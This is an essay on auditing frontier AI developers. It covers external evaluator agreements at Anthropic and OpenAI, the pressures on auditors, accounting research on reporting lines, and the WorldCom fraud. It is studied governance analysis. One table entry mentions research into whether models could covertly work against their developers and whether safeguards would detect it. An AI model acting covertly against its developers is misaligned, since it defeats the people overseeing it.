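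With this material, the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument was sound and whether its claims about the models' abilities matched their own measurements. They could not establish that the documents were complete or that the answers were true. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so the method could catch an honest mistake in the reasoning but would probably fail against a developer that was trying to deceive them. Anthropic's directors would learn from such a review that competent outsiders found the argument sound, given what management had told them.

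A later review shows that outsiders can challenge a developer's conclusions even with limited evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development, and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

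An internal auditor could have made the same criticism, but only to the board. METR published it, so a chief executive could not suppress it by persuading the directors to ignore it. However, the criticism was mostly about reasoning. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave out the evidence itself. If someone had discarded unfavourable survey answers before writing the summary, the reviewers might not have known.

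### Embedded evaluators and the people they report to

Outside auditors can see more than summaries if they work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give external evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

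Anthropic announced its terms ten days later. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. The access resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-3, which would let the auditors examine anything.

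Anthropic has three tiers of external evaluators, and METR is in the one with the best terms. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and, although they are called external, need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, started in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

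OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, on more limited terms. Long extracts appear in a blog post by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
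| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing the inside of models | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff have said, Apollo can report the refusal. These protections are useful, but thezvi objects that the access is nothing like an employee's and that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Homewood and colleagues give that job to a compliance reviewer. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat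 from Altman's pledge.

In practice, most of these evaluators report to the public, after redactions, and to the company staff they work with. Goodfire mainly serves the researchers. The terms reported for both companies cover publication in some detail but mention no duty to report to the board and no right to meet the directors without management. This gap is strange because, under the White House Accord, a board committee receives reports from external auditors. OpenAI presents its agreements as part of keeping the Accord, so its directors should presumably get the reports in some form. They can read whatever the evaluators publish, but the public version may lack the confidential evidence a director would most need before approving a release.

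Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and the relevant executives, and publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Homewood and colleagues also expect the board and management to receive a detailed report, but they leave open whether "the company or reviewer" sends it. If the company sends it, an executive can add a covering memo, hold the report back until after a launch, or reduce the findings to two slides. The board would then get management's framing of the findings, even though it had paid for independent assurance. One sentence in the contract could prevent this by requiring the auditor to send the full report to the audit committee at the same time as management.

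### Who hires and pays the outsider

An outside auditor hired by management can have the same problem as a chief audit executive paid by management. Critics quoted by The Indian Express point out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Under the timetable CNA reported, the Accord's signatories have to hire their external auditors a month before the target date for their board committees to meet. Where no suitable committee exists yet, executives will probably choose the auditor. American law avoids this for financial accounts by making a listed company's audit committee responsible for appointing and paying the external auditor. A developer's board could do the same for safety audits without waiting for a law.

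Outside auditors' payment arrangements vary a lot. METR's *Featured Research* page states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though developers have provided access and free use of their models. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, a condition Accenture plainly does not meet. An unfavourable report from Faculty could harm a partnership worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation fee.

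Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator, which still needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. Without access, even a capable non-profit has little to publish. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence may lead assessors to soften critical conclusions. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company and payment not to depend on results. They also suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay the auditors, but they do not recommend a particular funding arrangement because there is little evidence on which works best.

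Whoever drafts the scope of an audit can keep a problem out of the report without editing it. METR asked to analyse internal incidents at OpenAI but got to assess only one training run. That narrower assessment may still be excellent, but a clean result would provide no evidence about the incidents. To limit this problem, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the scope as they find things, and assume the worst where a company refuses access without good reason. When an audit is voluntary, the auditor can insist on such terms only if it is prepared to give up the engagement.

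Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, adds that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other engineers less candid with evaluators. Anthropic, by contrast, has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

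Professional auditors complain that the Accord does not settle these matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The same firm could help design a developer's controls, assess them under a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that satisfies the Accord. Federal News Network published a similar complaint from an auditor worried that careless competitors will undercut those who do the work properly.

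Both writers make their living from audits. Desai runs Schellman, which sells the kind of accredited AI assurance she wants the industry to adopt, and rules based on accreditation could favour her firm over small non-profits such as METR. But the gap she describes is real, and a legal commentary in the National Law Review also notes that the Accord sets no technical standards for auditors and names no auditors. Politics may also make it hard to agree on who qualifies. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials had distrusted the best-suited evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement with many supporters who favour slowing AI development.

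### What internal audit could add

Supporters of internal audit can reply that outside auditors often have access for only a limited time, while internal auditors have it all year. Apollo's team is due to leave OpenAI after four months. An internal auditor would still be there if the company changed a safeguard in the fifth month, and could check whether managers had fixed the problems Apollo found. This argument is weaker when outside auditors stay embedded in a company long term, as METR's might at Anthropic. But Anthropic can end that arrangement, whereas a board that controls its chief audit executive's job can keep her in place against management's wishes.

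Internal audit can also help outside findings reach the board. A chief audit executive who reports functionally to the audit committee can pass on an outside report unedited, including the parts that the company removed from the public version. She can also tell the directors what the outsiders asked to see and did not get, which is probably more useful than forwarding a report the outsiders could send themselves. But a captured auditor would be one more person who could soften the findings, so it is safer for the outsiders to write to the committee directly and for internal audit to comment separately.

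In other respects, the two kinds of auditor complement each other. Co-sourcing would allow internal auditors to check a company's answers against its records before METR relies on them. Outsiders can compare developers, speak to the public, and question a founder whom employees would be afraid to challenge. They could also check whether internal audit has dropped or weakened findings. Brundage and colleagues describe outside auditing as a complement to internal safety practices, so they object to internal audit only as a substitute for outside auditing.

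Internal and outside auditors compete for access, because a developer has security reasons to limit how many people get it and engineers have limited time for interviews. A developer that has just given an outside team on-site access may tell its internal auditors to wait. Another may cite its internal team as a reason to give outsiders only documents. The audit committee could prevent some of this by approving both access plans together.

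A large developer may have more trouble finding auditors than paying for them. If an internal auditor cost $300,000 a year, one AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost about as much as the three-person team that Schuett suggested as a start. A company that spends billions on computing can afford both. But Brundage and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. Six people at one developer would equal 12% to 29% of METR's staff, or 30% to 40% of Apollo's. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security consultant, Jacob Krell, who thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. If developers start hiring internal auditors from the same small pool, the outside teams could shrink.

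Directors' attention may be the scarcest resource. Suppose METR reports that the risk from a model is low, and in the same week internal audit reports that staff broke the test protocol. Both can be right, since a model can be safe even if the company tested it badly. Executives who want to launch will quote METR, whose name carries more weight, and a committee with 20 minutes for the subject may treat the internal finding as a formality. Combined assurance is supposed to prevent this. Here, the chief audit executive would have to tell the directors that METR had not examined the protocol.

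## Whether reporting to the board changes what auditors report

Supporters and critics of internal audit disagree about whether auditors are franker when they answer to the board. Accounting researchers have studied parts of this question through experiments with practising auditors and data on companies. Most of their studies concern fraud or errors in the accounts.

### Finding a flaw and reporting it

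In 1981, the economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. She was writing about external auditors, but the definition also suits internal ones. Discovery depends mostly on the auditor's skill, time and access to records, while reporting depends on the auditor's independence.

Her definition turns the earlier rough calculation about a captured auditor's clean reports into a formula. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that a safety process has a serious flaw. Let d be the chance that the auditor finds the flaw if it exists, and s the chance that she suppresses a flaw she has found. Audit quality in DeAngelo's sense is then d(1 − s). If the auditor never raises a false alarm, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is:

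p(1 − d(1 − s)) / [p(1 − d(1 − s)) + 1 − p]

The numerator is the chance that the process is flawed and the board hears nothing, because the auditor either missed the flaw or didn't report it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the process is sound.

Suppose that p is 0.3 and d is 0.6. Out of 1,000 processes, 300 have a serious flaw and the auditor finds 180 of them. If she reports them all, the board gets 820 clean reports, and 120 of those (15%) cover a flawed process. If she suppresses half of what she finds, the board gets 910 clean reports, and 210 of them (23%) are wrong. Other values of d and s give these results:

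| Flaws the auditor finds | Found flaws she suppresses | Flaws the board hears about | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 60% | 15% |
| 60% | 25% | 45% | 19% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 23% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 19% |
| 20% | None | 20% | 26% |
| Any share | All | None | 30% |

Cutting suppression from 50% to 25% of findings helps the board as much as raising detection from 60% to 90% of flaws, because either change increases the number of flaws reported by half. An independent auditor who finds only 20% of the flaws and reports them all gives the board less information than one who finds 60% and suppresses half of them. A reporting line to the board can only reduce suppression, so its value depends on how much the auditors find.

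Directors would have trouble estimating s from the reports they receive. Over ten audits, the honest auditor in this example would report 1.8 serious flaws on average and the half-captured one 0.9. But the honest auditor would have a 44% chance of reporting one flaw or none, compared with 77% for the half-captured one, so a year with few reported flaws is weak evidence that anyone is holding findings back.

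Real auditors can also understate a flaw rather than suppress it, for example by rating a serious risk as moderate. Most experiments measure this kind of understatement. In the formula, a flaw counts as suppressed if the auditor rates it below the level at which directors would have acted.

### Experiments on the reporting line

In a typical experiment, researchers give practising auditors a written case, vary one or two details at random, and compare the answers. Because the details vary at random, they are probably the cause of any difference in the answers. The weakness is that the auditors are judging a fictional company and face no consequences for their answers.

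In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud in cases where that risk varied. Some were to report to management and others directly to the audit committee. Those reporting to the committee gave lower assessments because they felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk. This is the opposite of what the rules on reporting lines are supposed to achieve.

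An auditor might feel this way because directors who hear about a high fraud risk can dismiss the manager, and he will know who reported it. They may also ask the auditor why she didn't notice it earlier. If she tells the manager instead, he can deal with the risk quietly and may even be grateful. Norman and colleagues conclude that the audit committee can itself threaten auditors' independence. The IIA offers the study to its members, although the result is hard to reconcile with its own advice. It accepts that giving committees more power may have created threats that nobody had considered.

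The study also tested whether it helps to break a fraud assessment into parts. Doing so affected internal auditors differently from external ones, and the effects did not match the expected benefits. An audit committee therefore can't count on a more detailed rating form to get franker answers.

Rodgers and AL Fayi (2019), in *Ethical pathways of internal audit reporting lines*, note that their participants were all highly experienced and that junior auditors might have answered differently. Junior auditors could be more willing to report bad news because they have seen fewer people punished for it, or less willing because they have less standing. Auditors recruited from an AI developer's research teams would know the technology well but be new to auditing, so it is hard to say which way the result would shift.

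Boyle (2012), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Report Type and Reporting Relationship*, found nearly the opposite. In his experiment, the chief audit executive reported primarily either to management or to the chair of the audit committee. Practising auditors assessed control risk, the risk that a company's controls fail to prevent or catch an error, as higher when the chief audit executive reported to the committee chair. Their fraud assessments were also higher, but that difference was only marginally significant. The work began as a doctoral dissertation, and Boyle, Todd DeZoort and Dana Hermanson published an article from it in 2015.

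The two results may be compatible. In the 2010 experiment, the auditors imagined delivering the bad news to the committee themselves, whereas in Boyle's the chief audit executive had the reporting line. An auditor might feel safer because the directors support her boss, and still dread telling them in person that the risk of fraud is high. If this guess is right, auditors could be most tempted to understate a problem in their private meetings with the directors.

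Boyle also varied what the internal auditors published. Some participants read that the auditors issued no public report, and others read that they issued a description of their activities, an assurance report on the company's controls, or both. Fraud assessments were higher when the auditors had to issue a public assurance report, but a description of their activities made no such difference. On this evidence, publishing an audit charter would not make an AI developer's auditors more cautious, but publishing an opinion on whether the safety controls work might.

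However, a more cautious assessment is not necessarily more accurate. An auditor who fears public blame could rate every risk as high, which would tell the board almost nothing about which process to fix. The experiment measured how high the ratings were, so it can't show whether the extra caution would have helped directors.

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) asked 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry to assess the risks of a major investment and recommend for or against it. Management wanted to make the investment, but the audit committee preferred not to. Half of the design concerned careers, with some participants reading that their company used internal audit as a training ground for future managers.

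Where internal audit served as a training ground, auditors who reported to management produced risk assessments closer to what management wanted than auditors who reported to the committee did. Where it did not, the reporting line made no significant difference to the assessments. Reporting to the committee thus seems to have protected the auditors who had the most to gain from pleasing executives.

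The recommendations, however, were unexpectedly more favourable when auditors reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. Directors who read only the recommendation would have formed a more favourable view of the investment than executives did. A developer's audit committee could reduce this problem by reading the individual risk ratings before the overall opinion. The case involved advice on an investment, though, and auditors may be stricter in a formal assurance report.

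Rodgers and AL Fayi describe the research on reporting lines as inconsistent, which seems fair. Outsiders still tend to think that reporting to the board helps. Eller (2014), in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, reviews a 2003 survey in which bank loan officers saw less protection against fraudulent reporting if internal auditors answered to management. His review, which draws heavily on surveys and interviews, concludes that reporting to the audit committee generally makes auditors more objective. The experiments support that conclusion less strongly, and they are better at separating the effect of the reporting line from other differences between companies.

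### Promotions, instructions and expert directors

Career incentives have had a more consistent effect than the reporting line, though not in every study. Rose, Rose and Norman, in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, asked 74 internal auditors whether they would resist management's use of accounting policies that count sales as revenue too readily. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were less objective than those at companies that did not use internal audit as a training ground for managers.

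Hoos and colleagues tested whether letting the board control promotions would help, and found that giving the audit committee more power also made the auditors less objective. Perhaps an ambitious auditor with two sets of superiors has more people to please. At an AI developer, some directors may want a successful launch as much as the chief executive does, and a board with power over an auditor's career protects her only if its members want to hear bad news.

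In his own experiment, Eller varied whether internal audit was a training ground for management and whether a fraud equalled 1% or 30% of the company's net income. Participants thought an auditor being groomed for management would be less likely to report the fraud to a superior, though they still agreed that the auditor had a duty to report it.

The size of the fraud did not affect how likely the auditors were to report it. It did affect how urgent they thought a report was, but only where internal audit was not a training ground for managers. Where it was, auditors considered a fraud of 30% of net income about as urgent to report as one of 1%. A delay in reporting could matter a great deal at a company about to release a model.

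In an experiment with auditors in the United States and India, Chacko (2020), *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, found that future managers and career auditors assessed fraud and control risks about equally, regardless of who received the report. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so this null result doesn't disprove the other findings, but it is a good reason not to treat the harm from rotation as settled.

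There is also an argument for rotation. In a survey and an experiment, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018, *The value to management of using the internal audit function*) found that managers rely more on recommendations from auditors who are training for management, mainly because they think these auditors have more natural ability. A research lead at an AI developer might likewise fix a fault sooner if the auditor who found it was a respected engineer.

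Suppose a career auditor finds 40% of serious flaws and reports every one, while a talented engineer on a two-year rotation finds 60%. Under the formula, the engineer is the better choice for the board only if she suppresses less than a third of what she finds.

A developer might also give auditors less to lose by reporting problems. Eller describes a 2008 experiment by Xu and Ziegenfuss, in which 185 internal auditors were more likely to report fraud if whistleblowers received cash or a long-term employment contract. Cash for each finding would tempt auditors to exaggerate. A multi-year contract for the chief audit executive that only the board could end early would offer similar security with less temptation.

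A supervisor's instructions can also affect auditors' decisions, even when nobody's career is at stake. *How the tone from the top influences internal auditors* (2019), published by the Vienna University of Economics and Business, summarises two experiments by Anne d'Arcy, a professor there, and her team. More than 70 auditors at a German and a Swiss listed company reviewed a set of internal controls and removed those they considered unnecessary. Their supervisor reminded one group that management wanted to cut costs, and the other that the supervisory board (the board that oversees management in German companies) wanted effective controls. The group reminded about costs removed more controls.

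The effect was particularly strong for complex controls with a broad scope, and was the same whether the message came by email or in person. In discussions afterwards, the auditors seemed to have adapted their decisions without realising it. WU's summary mentions no group that received neither message, so the experiments can't show whether the cost message made auditors laxer or the board's message made them stricter.

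D'Arcy concludes that an extra reporting line to the supervisory board can create conflicting goals and unwanted side effects. Her results also suggest an easy precaution. If auditors respond to whoever spoke to them last, the chair of the audit committee could brief the whole team before an important audit, such as an audit of the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release. The team would then hear from the chair as well as from any product executive who reminds them about the launch date.

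Auditors can also respond sensibly to the pressures on executives. In *Internal Auditors' Evaluation of Fraud Factors in Planning an Audit* (2008), internal auditors took managers' stronger performance incentives into account in their fraud assessments and changed their audit plans to match. An auditor who learned that a bonus depended on a launch date might look harder at the tests that could delay it. The study is encouraging about whether auditors would detect problems, but it doesn't show that they would report them.

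Another common proposal is to put more experts on the board. Norman, Rose and Suh (2011), in *The Effects of Disclosure Type and Audit Committee Expertise*, tested the idea on 73 chief audit executives and their deputies, the people who make these decisions in practice. They read about a company that had understated a lease liability and decided how much of the error management had to correct. The company's audit committee had a lot of financial expertise in some versions of the case and little in others.

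Participants thought the expert committee had more power over management, but they did not demand larger corrections. In the case, senior management appointed and dismissed internal audit staff, subject to the committee's approval, which may have limited the effect of the committee's expertise. AI experts on a developer's board could ask better questions and understand the answers, but this study gives no reason to expect that their presence alone would make auditors firmer with management.

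### Evidence from company data

Companies' accounts and records cover decisions that had real consequences, unlike those in the experiments. But companies choose their own auditors and reporting lines. A chief executive who wants honest accounts may hire good auditors, but would have kept honest accounts even without them. This makes it hard to tell whether internal audit improves companies or well-run companies are more likely to invest in it.

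Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009) studied earnings management, the use of accounting choices to steer reported profit. They scored internal audit functions on six features, including the auditors' experience, training and objectivity. Companies with higher scores showed fewer signs of earnings management. They had smaller abnormal accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting adjustments and that the company's circumstances do not explain. They were also less likely to meet analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them by very little.

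The score combines all six features, so the study can't show which of them account for the association. A company might score highly because its auditors are experienced and well trained, even if the reporting line contributes little. The study therefore supports the claim that good internal audit is associated with cleaner accounts, but it is weak evidence that reporting to the board makes auditors franker.

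Ege (2015) studied misconduct by management, which is closer to what directors of an AI developer would need to hear about. Companies with better internal audit, again measured by a combined score, were less likely to have such misconduct, even after he controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. He could not measure how honest the executives were to begin with, which might explain part of the result.

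There is also a bias in the other direction. Researchers can only count discovered misconduct, and good internal auditors presumably help uncover it. If so, companies with good auditors would look worse in the data than they are, and the true benefit could be larger than Ege found. Nobody knows how far the two biases offset each other.

Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, come closest to testing DeAngelo's definition on internal auditors. They treated competence and independence as interdependent parts of quality, and found that internal audit was an effective check on financial reporting only where both were present. One would expect this result if quality is the product of detection and reporting, because auditors can inform the board of a problem only if they are competent enough to find it and independent enough to report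 it.

This result is the best company-level support for having auditors report to the board, because it suggests that doing so makes a difference if the auditors are competent. But it is still an association, and a company that hires competent auditors and protects their independence probably takes care over its accounts in other ways too. For AI developers, the result also implies that even a perfectly drafted charter would achieve little if the auditors could not understand the work.

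Christ and colleagues (2015) used company data and interviews with practitioners to link rotating internal auditors into management with poorer financial reporting. Their result agrees with most of the experiments on internal audit as a training ground for managers, which makes a causal effect more plausible than either kind of evidence would alone. But companies that rotate their auditors may also see internal audit as less important and spend less on it, which could explain the poorer reporting.

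The study of perceived risk that Schuett cites, by Carcello, Eulerich, Masli and Wood (2020), has a stronger design in one respect, because it compared units within the same company. Differences between companies therefore can't explain why managers of audited units saw a greater decline in risk. However, auditors tend to choose units that look risky at the time. If a unit's risk score was 8 out of 10 partly because of a bad quarter, the score would probably fall the next year even without an audit.

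A cleaner test would need companies that had no choice about internal audit. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have it, so researchers might be able to compare companies that had to set it up with similar ones on Nasdaq. But companies choose where to list, and those most opposed to internal audit could have chosen Nasdaq to avoid it.

None of these studies gives a value for s. They measure profits, misconduct or perceived risk, and a company could do well on all three because its auditors deterred problems, found more of them, or reported them more honestly. The example's 50% suppression rate is therefore only an illustration, as is any lower rate that supporters of internal audit might assume.

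### What directors hear about other risks

An error in the accounts is unusually easy to expose. Detailed rules define what counts as an error, outside auditors check the same numbers, and a later correction may reveal that internal auditors knew about it. A weak test for dangerous capabilities may never be discovered if nobody misuses the model. An auditor who doesn't report such a test is less likely to be caught, so auditors could suppress these findings more often than the research on financial reporting suggests.

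*Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam, 2009) reports the experiment most relevant to what boards hear about risk. The researchers sent a questionnaire to all 300 certified internal auditors in the profession's Australian institute, and 117 replied. The case described Alpha, a fictional construction company where an internal auditor had discovered a serious breakdown in the procedures for managing risk in contract specifications. The researchers chose a non-financial problem because the external auditors were less likely to find it.

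Company policy required Tim, the chief internal auditor, to write a special report for the audit committee, but he could instead fix the procedures quietly. Participants rated how likely he was to make the report, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely). The researchers asked about Tim because people tend to answer sensitive questions more honestly when the questions are about someone else.

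Two details varied. The audit committee was either strong and closely involved with internal audit, or met only the minimum requirements and had little to do with the auditors. Tim had either just reviewed the company's risk management or had also helped to run it, for example by imposing procedures and deciding how to respond to risks. The average ratings were as follows:

| | Tim had only reviewed risk management | Tim had also helped to run it |
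|---|---|---|
| Strong, closely involved committee | 7.11 | 5.32 |
| Weaker, more distant committee | 7.30 | 5.06 |

The strength of the committee made almost no difference. Tim's involvement in risk management lowered the rating by about two points, or nearly one standard deviation, a large effect for an experiment of this kind. Part of the reason must be that he would have been reporting a failure of his own work, and according to the case, the breakdown could affect the performance assessments of those involved.

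Participants also doubted that either committee would discover the problem without Tim. They rated the likelihood at 3.8 out of 9 for the strong committee and 3.3 for the weak one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This does not show that reporting to the board is useless, because Tim had a reporting line to the audit committee in every version of the case. The experiment compared a strong committee with a weak one and did not test a reporting line to management. The strong committee also had both better members and a closer relationship with the auditors. Participants might have expected better members to be harsher about Tim's mistakes, which could have cancelled out the benefit of the closer relationship. The researchers thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

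The result about Tim's involvement is relevant to the White House Accord. If the signatories' new internal teams help write the minimum standards for controls and later find that a control does not work, they will be in the same position as the version of Tim who had helped run risk management. Auditors do take on such work in practice. In the same survey, the Australian auditors reported, on average, close to "limited" responsibility for imposing risk management processes, which the IIA says they should not do.

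Auditors seem to find problems at the top of a company especially hard to report. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), internal auditors were less likely to classify a poor "tone at the top" (the leaders' attitude to controls) as a material weakness than a fault in a specific process. They were somewhat less likely to classify a process fault as material if management had the main influence over internal audit. The experiment also raised the possibility that auditors under the audit committee's control play down the committee's own failings.

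At an AI developer, the corresponding problem might be a chief executive who makes it clear that safety tests must never delay a launch. That attitude could do more damage than any single broken control because it would affect every test. But an auditor would find it much harder to demonstrate than a missing log. Someone outside the company may have to raise the problem, or the directors may have to notice it themselves.

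Auditors are also more lenient about information in less prominent places. In the 2011 experiment on the understated lease, some versions showed the error on the balance sheet and others only in a footnote. The chief audit executives and their deputies required smaller corrections in the footnote, just as external audit partners had in an earlier experiment. The invented case of the ten discarded test runs also concerned a footnote. An auditor who was similarly lenient about footnotes might have accepted the exclusions because the headline figure was arithmetically correct.

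The audit charter can help by making clear that such matters are part of the auditor's job. Eller cites a 1991 survey of 653 directors of internal auditing that covered 14 kinds of wrongdoing, from violations of public safety to financial fraud. The directors were less likely to report something if they felt that neither their job nor their conscience required it. An auditor whose charter mentions only "risk management" might leave a doubtful capability test to the safety team. She would find that harder to justify if the charter named the safety framework and release decisions.

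An audit committee could estimate both halves of audit quality, finding problems and reporting them, at its own company rather than keep relying on studies of other industries. It could hire an outside firm to plant 20 harmless errors in copies of test records the auditors will examine, without telling them which records. If the auditors' working papers mentioned 12 of the errors and the reports to the committee mentioned six, the auditors would have found 60% of the errors and reported half of those they found.

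These figures would be rough with only 20 errors, since six out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 54%. The test would also tend to understate suppression, because an error that an auditor noticed but never wrote down would count as one she had missed. The auditors might behave better than usual if they suspected a test. The outside firm would have to keep a list of every planted error so that nobody used the altered records to decide whether a model was safe to release.

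## What internal audit told the board at WorldCom, Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank

Official investigations of corporate scandals deal with auditors who had a lot to lose by reporting a problem, whereas auditors in an experiment lose nothing. The investigators could also often read what people wrote at the time. Investigators produced this kind of record for WorldCom, an American telephone company, and for two American banks, Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank. For each company, it matters whom the internal auditors reported to, what they knew, what they told the board and when, and what the directors did.

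### WorldCom: auditors who reported to the finance chief

Between 1999 and 2002, WorldCom staff directed by chief financial officer Scott Sullivan made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries. Most of the fraud involved line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data, which made up about half of the company's expenses. In 2001, Sullivan's staff began to record some of these costs as capital spending, as if WorldCom had bought equipment, so that they reduced profit a little each year instead of all at once. Over five quarters, the staff moved about $3.85 billion out of expenses.

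After the fraud came to light, the board asked three new directors to investigate. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found that internal audit had reported to Sullivan in most respects. Members of the team also attended every audit committee meeting, and the committee's duties included approving any dismissal of Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit. But the committee met only three to five times a year, usually for about an hour, and had little influence over what the auditors examined.

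This arrangement made the fraud harder to find. Internal audit left the accounts to Arthur Andersen, the external auditor, mainly to avoid duplicating work. One employee told the investigators that the team also didn't want to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard". Accountants who suspected the entries were wrong didn't go to Cooper because they understood that she reported to Sullivan. Her team also had only one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies.

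The auditors came close to finding the fraud in late 2001, when they audited capital spending. In December, they received a chart that listed $2.3 billion of spending under "Corporate", about a third of the company's total for the first three quarters. Glyn Smith, a manager on the team, emailed to ask what kinds of projects this covered. Beresford and colleagues could not find out what answer he got, if any. Soon afterwards, someone removed most of the amount from the chart. In their final report, the auditors gave a corporate figure of $174 million, with a footnote saying that it excluded line costs, among other things. Line costs did not belong in a chart of capital spending, but the auditors were focusing on spending in the field and did not pursue the matter.

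Cooper's relations with Sullivan got worse in early 2002. Her team concluded that the wireless business had set aside too little money for unpaid bills, and she raised this with Andersen. Sullivan screamed at her over the audit. Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, supported her team in these conflicts. In April, the board forced out the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, and the company replaced Andersen with KPMG.

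In late May, Cooper's team brought forward a follow-up audit of capital spending that it had planned for late 2002 or 2003. Employees later gave the investigators different reasons for this, including an article about a former employee's concerns over WorldCom's accounting. The investigators thought a recent inquiry by the securities regulator, doubts left over from the 2001 audit or Sullivan's behaviour might also have contributed.

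On 29 May, an employee who compiled reports on capital spending told the auditors that some of the differences between those reports came from "prepaid capacity", an adjustment of about $800 million a quarter. He said he didn't understand it, although he had helped record it. Within a week, the controller, David Myers, emailed Cooper to ask what there was to audit when the company was spending so little.

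About a week later, Cooper mentioned the adjustment to Sullivan, who explained that it was line costs recorded as capital spending. He asked her to delay the audit until the third quarter and then review only second-quarter figures, saying management had things to "clean up" in a restructuring. An audit of the second quarter alone would have missed all five quarters that contained the false entries. Sullivan later suggested writing off the amounts in the restructuring, so the delay might well have hidden them.

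Cooper ignored the request. Gene Morse, another manager on her team, got access to the accounting system and soon found the entries, which stood out because they were very large round sums. Andersen had repeatedly asked for access to the company's ledger, and WorldCom's staff had refused. The internal auditors succeeded partly because they could see records that Andersen could not.

Cooper had already bypassed management early in the audit by telling Bobbitt and KPMG's lead partner, Farrell Malone, about the entries. She also told Bobbitt that Sullivan was resisting. Both men encouraged her to continue but wanted more information before they involved the full committee. On 17 June, she and Smith went to see the accountant who had made one of the entries, then the head of general accounting, and finally Myers. The first two said they could not explain the entries. Myers admitted he had no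 support for them and said he would not create any.

On the morning of 20 June, Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait the rest of the week before informing the audit committee. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day. Some of the directors without accounting experience found Sullivan's arguments reasonable, and some wondered whether KPMG understood the industry. The committee gave him until Monday to make his case in writing. On Monday, KPMG rejected the argument and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. The company fired Sullivan and obtained Myers' resignation. It announced the misstatement on 25 June, less than four weeks after the auditors first heard of prepaid capacity.

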